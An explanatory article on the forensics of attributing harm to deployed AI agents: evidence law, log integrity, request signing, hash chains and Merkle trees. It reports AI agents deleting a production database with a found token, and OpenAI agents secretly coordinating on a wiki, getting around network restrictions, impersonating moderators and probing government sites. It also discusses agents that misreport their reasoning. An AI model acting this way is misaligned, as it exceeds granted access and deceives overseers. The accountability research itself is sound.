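# How a deployed AI system could credibly show it did not cause an incident

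## What a claim of non-involvement has to show

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, changing a database, sending email or making a payment. When harm occurs close to an agent, the operator (the company or public body that runs it) may make a claim of non-involvement, which is a claim that the AI system did not cause the incident. The operator has to convince an investigator, who may be a regulator, a court, a police force, the victim or an independent examiner. The evidence comes from computer forensics, cryptography, chip hardware, the testing of AI models and the law of evidence, and it varies a good deal in strength.

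A single log entry can prove that an agent deleted a file, but the lack of an entry can't prove that it didn't unless the investigator also knows that the log would have recorded a deletion. Courts have dealt with the same problem. In *United States v. Robinson* (1976), a bank robbery case, the Second Circuit let the US government use the lack of any record of receipt to show that a witness had not received a check on the day of the robbery. The court held that such an inference is legitimate where somebody would ordinarily have recorded the event.

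Under North Carolina's Rule 803(7), which closely follows the federal rule, the absence of a record can be evidence that something did not happen if two conditions are met. The UNC School of Government's *708.8 Absence of Records* explains that the record-keeper must have regularly kept records of such matters, and nothing about the source or circumstances may suggest that the records are untrustworthy. Bank statements usually meet both conditions, so a statement showing no deposit can help convict an employee who claims to have deposited the money. An agent's logs may meet neither, because they are often incomplete and the party that keeps them is under suspicion.

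### A deletion at 14:05 UTC

In a fictional case, a software firm runs a support agent built on a model it rents from the developer. A customer opens a ticket about slow queries and gives the support desk an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder send commands to the customer's account at a cloud host. At 14:05 UTC the customer's database disappears. The customer blames the agent. The firm replies that the agent read some settings, suggested a change and closed the ticket at 14:02.

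A similar, real deletion happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small company, PocketOS, with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. According to Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found a token on the user's machine and sent a request with valid credentials, which Railway's system honored as it would a command from a person or a script. Railway later recovered the data. Railway and the customer both attributed the deletion to the agent. If they had disagreed, the request alone would not have shown who was right, because anyone with the token could have sent the same one.

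In the fictional case the evidence lies with four parties.

| Party | What it holds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The ticket conversation; activity of its own staff and scripts; a list of who has the token; perhaps a backup | What the agent did outside the conversation |
| Firm (the operator) | The agent's transcripts and runtime logs; its instructions, settings and stored credentials | What other holders of the token did |
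| Cloud host | The delete request, with its time, token and network address; perhaps a backup | Whether an agent, a person or a script sent it |
| Model's developer | Requests and replies under the firm's account; the model version; the weights | Whether the firm's software carried out a command as the model wrote it |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and determine how it responds. A transcript records the inputs, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results for one agent run. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, such as "run this command on that database". The software around the model carries out the request.

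This scattering is normal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several vendors are involved, perhaps nobody has the complete trace. The scattering also leaves the customer unable to begin tracing the incident. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how existing complaint routes fail because there is no technical link between what a victim observes and the session logs held by the model's developer.

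### Identity, integrity, completeness, causation

The firm's denial contains four separate claims, and an investigator can accept one while rejecting the rest.

To establish identity, the claim has to show which model, which copy of it and which account acted. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, and one model may serve thousands of accounts at once, so recognizing the model's habits in an incident does not single out the firm's agent. Credentials often do not single it out either. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, notes that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to attribute an action to a particular agent. At 14:05 the support agent, a human technician and the customer's own nightly script may all have held the customer's token. The firm may also run dozens of copies of the agent, and clearing the one that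 handled the ticket does not clear the others. Saying that the agent had no permission to delete anything does little to help, because an agent can use a token it comes across, as the PocketOS agent did. Goli also observes that a policy of minimal access does not prove what access an agent had at the time.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the records since the software wrote them. The main tools for checking this are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Changing one character of a transcript changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different transcript with the same hash. If someone outside the firm recorded the hash on the day of the incident, an investigator can recompute it months later and compare the two. A digital signature is a code that the signer produces from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can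 check that the secret key signed this exact text. Nian and colleagues grade records on a scale that runs from no protection, through logs that only allow additions and logs whose entries are linked by hashes, to signed records that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed were tamper-evident, meaning that an examiner could detect later changes. A valid signature doesn't show that a log is accurate, because a firm can sign a false one.

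A log is complete if it captured everything relevant and the firm handed all of it over. Completeness is usually the hardest part of a denial to establish. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) write in *HANSARD* that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". A firm might produce forty signed, unaltered transcripts for the afternoon in question but withhold a forty-first, or never have recorded it because logging was off. Similarly, Nian and colleagues' measure of how much of a run the log covers cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but was not logged. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

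An incomplete log entry can weaken a claim of non-involvement as much as a missing one. If the firm's log records a call to the database at 14:05 but not the command it carried, the call could have been a harmless query or the deletion. Nian and colleagues show that leaving out a single required field can make a whole class of questions undecidable, however many events the log contains. In a dispute about 14:05, the time of each action is likely to be such a field. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automated rule-checker, the logs rarely included human approvals and never included timestamps.

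In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, by comparing disk images from before and after each action. OpenClaw's transcripts link every tool call to its timestamped result through a shared identifier. A separate runtime log records the start and end of each call, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript. But when OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. If a customer complains two days after an incident, the log needed to check the transcript may be gone. The transcript also lacks some of the model's reasoning, because developers of leading models return only summaries of it, and OpenClaw does not keep the full context the model had when it acted.

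The remaining claim is that the agent acted but its action did not cause the harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A mismatch like this can also support the firm's claim, for example if the agent tried to delete a database and the host refused the command.

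An agent can cause harm that would have happened anyway, so showing that the harm would have happened without the agent does not establish non-involvement. HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues propose and which exists only as a design, would estimate an agent's effect by replaying the incident with and without the agent's action. The effect is the probability of harm in the full replay minus the probability of harm in the replay without the action. This calculation can miss a cause when agents are redundant. Suppose a firm runs two interchangeable agents on one ticket queue. Agent A sent the command that deleted a database, but if it had not, agent B would have taken the ticket and sent the same command. Removing A alone changes nothing, so A's effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of B. Removing both saves the database, for a joint effect of 1. The proposed remedy is to hold B to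 what it actually did, which was nothing, and then remove A. A's effect is then 1, so A counts as a cause.

Failing to find a cause this way does not clear anyone. The search covers a limited number of combinations, and Sardianos and colleagues insist that an empty result means only that the search found no cause within its limits, "never exoneration". Methods that work backward through a transcript prove even less. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a technique for identifying which earlier inputs bear on an agent's action. It warns that the chains the technique recovers describe evidence in the visible history but do not establish what happened inside the model or who is responsible.

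The firm's denial could mean any of three things, and the importance of these four claims differs greatly between them. If the firm means that the agent did nothing to the database, its defense depends almost entirely on completeness, because one unrecorded command would disprove it. If it means that the agent acted but did not cause the loss (perhaps the agent restarted the database at 14:03, and the customer's cleanup script deleted it two minutes later), the firm needs evidence about the script, which the customer holds. It still has to rule out a second, unrecorded command. If it means that someone else's copy did it, such as one that the customer's contractor ran under another account, the dispute is about identity, and the best evidence is in other people's logs. An operator that first says "it did nothing" and then, once the host produces its records, says "it acted but did not cause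 this" has shown that its own records, or its reading of them, were inadequate.

### Whom the investigator distrusts

The firm's unsupported denial adds little evidence. The firm holds most of the records, chooses which to hand over and stands to pay if the agent is found responsible. An innocent firm and a guilty one would both deny involvement, so the denial does not help distinguish them, whoever carries the burden of proof. Sardianos and colleagues assume that "the record is produced by the suspects". In their scheme, a sealed log from one source supports only a description of its contents, even with proofs of integrity and completeness. Naming a responsible party requires evidence of causation and corroboration from an independent organization. A denial becomes more useful as it gets more specific, because other parties' records might contradict it. For example, the host's or the developer's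 records might contradict the statement "The agent closed the ticket at 14:02".

The value of the records depends on who might be lying. In one case the operator is honest and the system is deceptive. The firm's engineers search in good faith and find nothing, because the agent gave a false account of its reasoning or acted through a channel that nobody logged. Sardianos and colleagues call such a system an anticipating agent, one that acts knowing that people are monitoring it and will later reconstruct what it did. Neither the engineers' sincerity nor the agent's statements about itself can then establish that it was not involved. An agent's confession deserves the same caution as its denial. Futurism noted that the PocketOS founder's account relied heavily on the AI's own diagnosis of what went wrong and so was not wholly reliable. An honest operator can also be unaware that its agents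 were involved. Goli recounts that OpenAI connected its agents to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

In another case, the operator is deceptive but the system is ordinary. The software recorded an accurate transcript, and the operator then deleted, changed or invented entries. Because the model is not deceptive, tests of its behavior are still informative if the operator supplies the right model. The most important evidence is the copies held by the host and the developer, which the operator cannot access.

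If the operator and the system are both deceptive, the investigator cannot rely on what the agent wrote or on the firm's records. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a dishonest record-keeper using only one organization's records. The most one can do is force an inconsistency between the records of different organizations. For example, the host's log might show a delete request at 14:05 from the firm's network address that does not appear in the firm's transcripts. That would not prove that the agent sent the request, since a technician at the firm could have, but the firm would have to explain the discrepancy.

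If an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, the records may still be sound, and they would show that the agent deleted the database. The firm could blame the attacker, but it could not claim that the agent was not involved.

### The Singapore Consensus on auditability

What an operator can show after an incident depends on what it set up beforehand. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report on agents, which lists unrecorded actions and untraceable actions among the main hazards. The report sets a principle of auditability to address unrecorded actions. It says that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterward.

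Under the principle, agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. They should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting, make it tamper-evident, protect the logs and use them for monitoring and alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer has to keep the audit trail coherent across organizations. Under a related principle, traceable identity, agents should have unique identifiers and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that they cannot pass on. The firm in the 14:05 case is both agent developer and deployer. If the firm and the host had followed both principles, the firm's transcripts would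 include the parameters of every database call, and the host's log might name the agent instead of a token that several parties shared.

All this is guidance, and Bengio and colleagues describe the companion report's findings as exploratory. The guidance covers much of what integrity and identity require. For completeness, it calls for broad capture but not for anyone to show that nothing went unlogged. Its practical advice on auditability also gives no task to model developers or cloud platforms, the two parties in the 14:05 case whose records the firm cannot edit. Both do have duties under traceable identity, where developers should supply verifiable information about a model's origin and platforms should tie credentials to a trusted environment.

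## How outsiders trace an incident to an AI system

An investigator who distrusts an operator's records can check records kept by others. Most web servers log the requests they receive. A typical entry lists the time, the page or command requested, the IP address (the network address the server replied to) and the user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that made the request. In the 14:05 case, the cloud host has such an entry for the delete request, and the firm cannot edit it.

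The user-agent string is easy to fake, because the sender's software writes it and can put any name in it. An IP address is harder to fake, because a sender that gave somebody else's address would not receive the server's reply. But many companies rent servers from cloud providers such as Microsoft's Azure, so the address often identifies only the cloud provider. These providers publish the ranges of addresses they own, so a lookup can show that a request came from Azure, but an outsider then needs Microsoft to say which customer had the address at that moment. If the request passed through a go-between, such as a service that opens web pages on a user's behalf, the server logged the go-between's address.

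Some other traces are public. Wikis keep earlier versions of their pages, with the time and account name of each edit. Web archives store dated copies of pages. Some security services open a link that a user submits and publish a report of what happened. In 2026, independent researchers used records like these to connect thousands of agent actions to OpenAI before the company disclosed them.

### The German wiki

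*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. The wiki was 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. It keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. The agents were answering series of timed questions that required looking up facts on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and advice. The researchers' best guess is that the agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it.

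The first successful edit dates from May 24, 2026. Activity jumped on June 16, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports about 13,000 edits over the next week. The wiki publishes its visitors' IP addresses, and addresses that the researchers connect with OpenAI began to appear on June 21. The edits stopped the next day, although the agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. On June 26, 33 such addresses visited the wiki. The edits resumed only for a short burst on July 1 and 2.

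The posts contained clues about their origin. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. On June 20 an agent posted a tip about its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that the tip had worked, so the two were probably running in the same kind of environment. Investigators later looked for similar agents on other sites and traced some of the activity to Azure addresses. Reuters noted that OpenAI sometimes uses Azure.

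| Evidence | How strongly it points to OpenAI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Account names that mention OpenAI | Weakly | Anyone can pick such a name, and a model from another developer may call itself OpenAI's |
| Azure addresses | Weakly | Azure has many other customers |
| A tip about the network that worked for a second agent | Weakly, though it suggests a single operator | Any operator can run many agents in identical environments |
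| Visits from OpenAI-related addresses | Strongly, as evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew of the wiki; moderately, as evidence that it ran the agents | Staff were looking into someone else's agents |
| Edits stopping a day after the first visit | Moderately | The task ended on schedule, the moderator blocked the agents, or OpenAI cut off a customer |
| OpenAI's confirmation | Very strongly | Hardly anything, since a company gains little by confessing to another's incident |

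*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), a report from the research lab Transluce, examines traffic through urlquery, a service that opens links and publishes what it finds. Requests there for many of the same data sources fell sharply on the same day that the wiki edits suddenly stopped. A moderator could have blocked the agents from the wiki but could not have ended their use of urlquery.

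Nearly all of the public evidence also fits a rival explanation, in which a customer rented OpenAI's models and ran the agents itself. The agents might still have used OpenAI's name, OpenAI's staff might still have visited the wiki to investigate, and the edits would have stopped when OpenAI suspended the customer's account. The posts about network restrictions might distinguish the two explanations, but only someone who knows OpenAI's internal systems could check them. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, while OpenAI holds the records of the agents' reasoning. Cable and colleagues note that OpenAI eventually settled the question by publicly confirming that the agents were its own.

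According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it on September 4. OpenAI's final report on the Hugging Face attack, published on August 26, did not explicitly mention the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026), who harshly criticizes the company's conduct here in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that its August 31 reply to a letter from members of Congress also left the wiki out, although one question rather clearly covered it. Unnamed sources in the Reuters story, which Willison quotes, said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

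OpenAI then issued a statement calling the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. The company compared it to incidents it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting them. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company also distinguished the wiki from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the case, but would not say when.

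OpenAI had not mentioned the agents, though none of these accounts describes it denying that they were its own. An investigator who took the August report for a full list of the summer's incidents would have wrongly cleared OpenAI of this one.

### From the wiki to government websites

Within hours of the wiki report, volunteers were finding more sites. According to Reuters, many of them searched for strings of data from the wiki that had appeared elsewhere at about the same time, for similar usernames, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and repeated phrases. His group found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Fortune (2026)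 reported a later batch of sites, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that had logged the agents' queries. Reuters could not verify every claim, and volunteers had not traced most of the sites in the Axios story to any company.

A match of this kind links a new site to the wiki, and to OpenAI only through the wiki. DseWiki was public the whole time, so anyone who found it could have copied the agents' names and phrases, and after September 4 those phrases were in the news. A match in a record from June is therefore much stronger evidence than one from October.

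Cable and colleagues found hacking attempts against three providers of public data: Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing overlapped, but made no direct link for New Mexico. They considered the evidence of agents using urlquery stronger from March 6, 2026 onward than for November 2025, when the requests were simpler and harder to connect with the same agents.

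Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, wrote that Transluce had tied the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Transluce's report ties them to the wiki agents, which Von Arx and colleagues consider a separate group. An operator needs to know which attribution is correct to search its logs for the right run.

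A week later the lab published a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It drew on urlquery and on Arquivo, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. It describes agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five states. The largest case was on June 17, when agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed. The department said it had seen no impact on its services.

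More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", presumably for OpenAI. Of those, 99.6% used a combination of settings that fits one question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-search tasks from Google. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. The match is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but weaker evidence of who ran them, because any developer can test its agents on a public question set and senders choose their own tags. The attribution to OpenAI is convincing mainly because the tag, the dates and the methods all fit activity that the company had confirmed.

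On May 28 and June 9, Arquivo captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen were attempted attacks, which seem to have failed. The archive, the period and the style all resembled the OpenAI activity, but Cable and colleagues wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI".

Similar tactics are a reason to look at OpenAI's logs, but they don't establish that an OpenAI model was responsible. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed benchmark runs in which models from other developers, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, had tried to get past a US government website's registration and bot checks. It also listed two cases of agents working through public web services with "Model and operator unknown".

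OpenAI's replies addressed only some of this activity. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or nonpublic information, and no changes to SEC data. It was still reviewing Transluce's findings, some of which Transluce itself called "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". In Australia, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' involvement when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that they had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI did not deny responsibility for any particular set of requests in these replies. The source of the Canadian requests remains unsettled, because Transluce has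 not confidently attributed them to OpenAI and OpenAI has not denied making them in these statements.

### What public records leave out

Majid and eight colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours investigating the same events using only public data. An early count by the company found 55 targeted websites, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. The full account, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents got into staging sites, which are test versions an organization uses before publishing changes. As far as the investigators know, all the data the agents retrieved there was public. The investigators also found attempts to open configuration files on other sites, but no sign that any had succeeded.

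Majid and colleagues concluded that public data could not settle whether the agents had seen anything sensitive, because some of the agents' methods had deleted the traces or put them out of outsiders' reach. Cable and colleagues give a similar warning about urlquery, where some scans are private.

An incident in Australia suggests that searches of the public record can miss serious cases. The Transluce datasets contained no known case of agents reaching nonpublic information, yet the Australian government said that OpenAI's agents had done so in June, at an agency that held the country's Medicare data. The government said it learned of the intrusion from OpenAI on September 10. An operator therefore gains little by pointing out that researchers searched the public record and found nothing worse.

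### Impersonation

An accused operator may reply that someone else imitated its traffic. How plausible this is depends on which trace the accusation relies on. OpenAI publishes the user-agent strings of its web crawlers and the IP addresses they use. If a request names OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, the website's owner can check whether it came from a listed address. A request that an impostor sent from an ordinary connection elsewhere will fail this check.

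The check is less useful when the address is unlisted. The request may come from an impostor or from one of the company's own agents running somewhere the crawler lists do not cover. Von Arx and colleagues report that the wiki agents used addresses at the cloud providers AWS and DigitalOcean, as well as Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Looking up those addresses would not have led to OpenAI.

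Usernames are even weaker evidence. Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents had posed as DseWiki's moderators, so even moderators' names were unreliable there. An outsider who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could easily have opened an account called OpenAIResearcher. Faking the whole episode was possible but would have been far harder, and there is no good reason to believe anyone did it. The impostor would have had to write thousands of posts on a wiki that hardly anyone read, then watch the public list of visitors and stop just after OpenAI's staff showed up.

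Impersonation would take much less effort in the 14:05 case. Anyone else with the customer's token could copy the agent's user-agent string, and the resulting entry in the host's log might look just like one from the agent.

### Signed requests

A digital signature is much harder to copy than a name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a standard for signing web requests in 2024, called HTTP Message Signatures or RFC 9421. A newer IETF project, Web Bot Auth, adapts it to crawlers and AI agents. It works like this:

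1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text from the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These might include the name of the website, the path of the page, and the method, which indicates whether the request is meant to read something or change it. The text also includes the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
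3. The software signs this text with the private key. It attaches the signature and a list of the covered parts to the request, along with a pointer to the key directory.
4. The website fetches the public key, rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part or signed with a different key.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for users, signs its requests. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives the location of the agent's key directory, which websites can use to verify the signatures. Amazon also offers signing for agents that use its hosted browser. Many other agents don't sign their requests.

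If a website keeps the signed request, an investigator can check the signature again later. The website has only the public key, so it could not have forged the request to shift blame to the operator. Its staff could, however, forge an entry in an ordinary server log.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the covered parts of a request, which may be few. Drafts of Web Bot Auth require the signature to cover the website's name but not the path or body of the request. In the 14:05 case, such a minimal signature would show that the agent contacted the cloud host at 14:05, but not whether it asked for a list of tables or for the deletion of the database. RFC 9421 lets a sender cover the body too, by signing a hash of it.

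Cloudflare lists ChatGPT agent as a bot that end users can control, so a valid signature could come from any user's session. The signature would point to the product but would not show who gave the instructions or which copy of the agent carried them out. A thief with the private key could also produce valid signatures, so an operator that blames a thief would need some evidence of the theft.

Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, partly because an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about it. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out one particular Boeing 747 while other information applies to all aircraft of that type. An instance identifier in the 14:05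 request would help show which of the firm's dozens of agents had sent it, which the token cannot show. But somebody else could copy the identifier unless a signature covered it.

A missing signature or identifier does not clear an operator. An operator that signs one product's traffic can send unsigned requests from another product, or from agents it is testing internally, as OpenAI was with the agents on DseWiki. When an agent works through an archive or a scanning service, the target website receives the service's request, without the operator's signature. A missing signature shows that an impostor sent the request only if the investigator already knows that every request leaving the operator's systems would have been signed. The missing record in *United States v. Robinson* had the same weakness as evidence. A website cannot establish from its own log that an operator signs every request,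 so the evidence would have to come from inside the operator.

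## Tamper-evident logs and outside witnesses

Most of an operator's internal records are ordinary files. In the 14:05 case, an administrator at the firm could delete a line from the agent's log without leaving a trace in the file. Tamper-evident logs use hashes so that an examiner can detect such an edit. They work well against an employee or intruder who later changes a log, but they restrain the company that owns the log only if someone outside the company holds part of the evidence.

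### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. The logging software computes

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The sign || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The software stores h_i beside entry i. Since each hash depends on the one before it, h_4 alone is a fingerprint of the first four entries and their order.

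Suppose the support agent's log originally contained these entries:

1. 13:58, opened the ticket
2. 14:00, scheduled a database command for 14:05
3. 14:01, suggested a change to the settings
4. 14:02, closed the ticket

The customer complains, and an employee of the firm changes entry 2 to "14:00, read the database settings". An investigator then recomputes each entry's hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, and compares the result with the hash stored beside the entry. Which check fails depends on how many of the stored hashes the employee also replaced.

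| What the employee replaced | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Entry 2 and h_2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Entry 2, h_2 and h_3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Entry 2, h_2, h_3 and h_4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Replacing h_2 repairs check 2 but breaks check 3, which takes h_2 as an input. Each replacement breaks the next check in the same way until the employee has replaced every later hash. The log is then consistent again, and the investigator can detect the change only with a copy of the original h_4 from somewhere else.

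Haber and Stornetta (1991) developed this kind of linking in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* to settle disputes such as who had an invention first. They compared it to a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a page later.

### Forward integrity

An intruder who takes over a logging machine can rebuild its chain just as the employee did. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property they called forward integrity, which means that an intruder cannot change entries from before the break-in without detection. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a cheap way to achieve it in 1998. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted server elsewhere. For each entry it then does the following:

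1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for the new chain hash. Only somebody with that key can compute the tag.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next one, and erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backward, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or compute valid tags for altered versions of entries 1 to 3. The trusted server, which knows the starting key, can compute every later key and check every tag. The intruder can still delete entries, but the server will notice the next time the two machines communicate. Schneier and Kelsey point out that to prevent deletion, an operator needs something physical, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer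 for this purpose.

In the 14:05 case, this scheme would stop an outside attacker, or an agent that had gained control of the logging machine, from rewriting earlier entries. It would do little to stop the firm, which set up the machine and could have kept a copy of the starting key. That key is enough to forge the whole log. Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the logging machine was trustworthy when it wrote them.

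### Merkle trees

To check entry 2 against the last hash of a chain, an investigator needs every later entry, so the check is slow for a long log. A support desk's log also contains other customers' tickets, which the firm may have good reason not to hand over.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the software would compute:

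- a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)
- left = H(a || b), right = H(c || d)
- root = H(left || right)

Changing any entry changes the root, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm gives the investigator the entry together with a and right. The investigator computes b from the entry, combines it with a to get left, combines that with right, and compares the result with the root. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the investigator doesn't see any other entry. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) brought these trees into time-stamping because checking a document against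 a published hash could take N steps in a chain but only about log2 N in a tree.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an outsider has the root from 14:02, when the log had four entries, and by evening it has eight. The new root is H(old root || rest), where "rest" is the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The firm provides "rest", and the outsider checks that hashing it with the old root gives the new root. If the firm had changed entry 2, it could not feasibly find a hash that passed this check. Most log sizes need several hashes, but about 20 are enough for a million entries.

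*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) combined the two proofs in a system for untrusted loggers. Its prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, where a traditional chain might have required 800 MB. It processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with signing offloaded. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may cheat from the first entry, while Schneier and Kelsey assume a trustworthy machine that somebody later breaks into. Crosby and Wallach's assumption seems to fit an operator accused of causing an incident better.

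### Why a chain does not bind its owner

The firm in the 14:05 case has the entries, the hashes and the key for any signatures, so it can change any entry and rebuild the log from there. It can also cut entries off the end, because the first three entries of a valid chain are also a valid chain. It can even keep two versions from the start, one for its engineers and one for investigators, which cryptographers call equivocation or a split view. An investigator who receives only the finished log cannot detect any of this.

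*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested how much tampering each layer of protection detects, using a log of 10,000 agent events altered at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected all ten swaps of events, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later hash covered that event. It also missed all ten forks, in which a second version of the log branched off from the real one, because each version was internally consistent.

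The good results for edits also depended on the forger not changing the later hashes. The prototype needed about 48 microseconds to record and chain an event, so an owner could rebuild a log of a million events in under a minute. Haber and Stornetta wrote in 1991 that the only way to cheat their linking scheme was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. An owner who holds the entire chain can easily do this unless someone else holds one of its hashes.

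### Timestamps and published roots

The firm can put a hash in somebody else's possession by getting a trusted timestamp. It sends the current hash of its log to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the tickets. RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, defines the usual format.

If the firm obtained a timestamp on h_4 at 14:03, an investigator can be confident that those four entries existed by then. Haber and Stornetta note that a timestamp is generally evidence only that nobody back-dated a document. The document may be much older than its timestamp, and its contents may be false. The firm could also have sent two versions of its log to the service at 14:03 and decided later which one to produce. A timestamp therefore protects against an operator that starts to cheat after learning of the complaint, but much less against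 one that prepared in advance.

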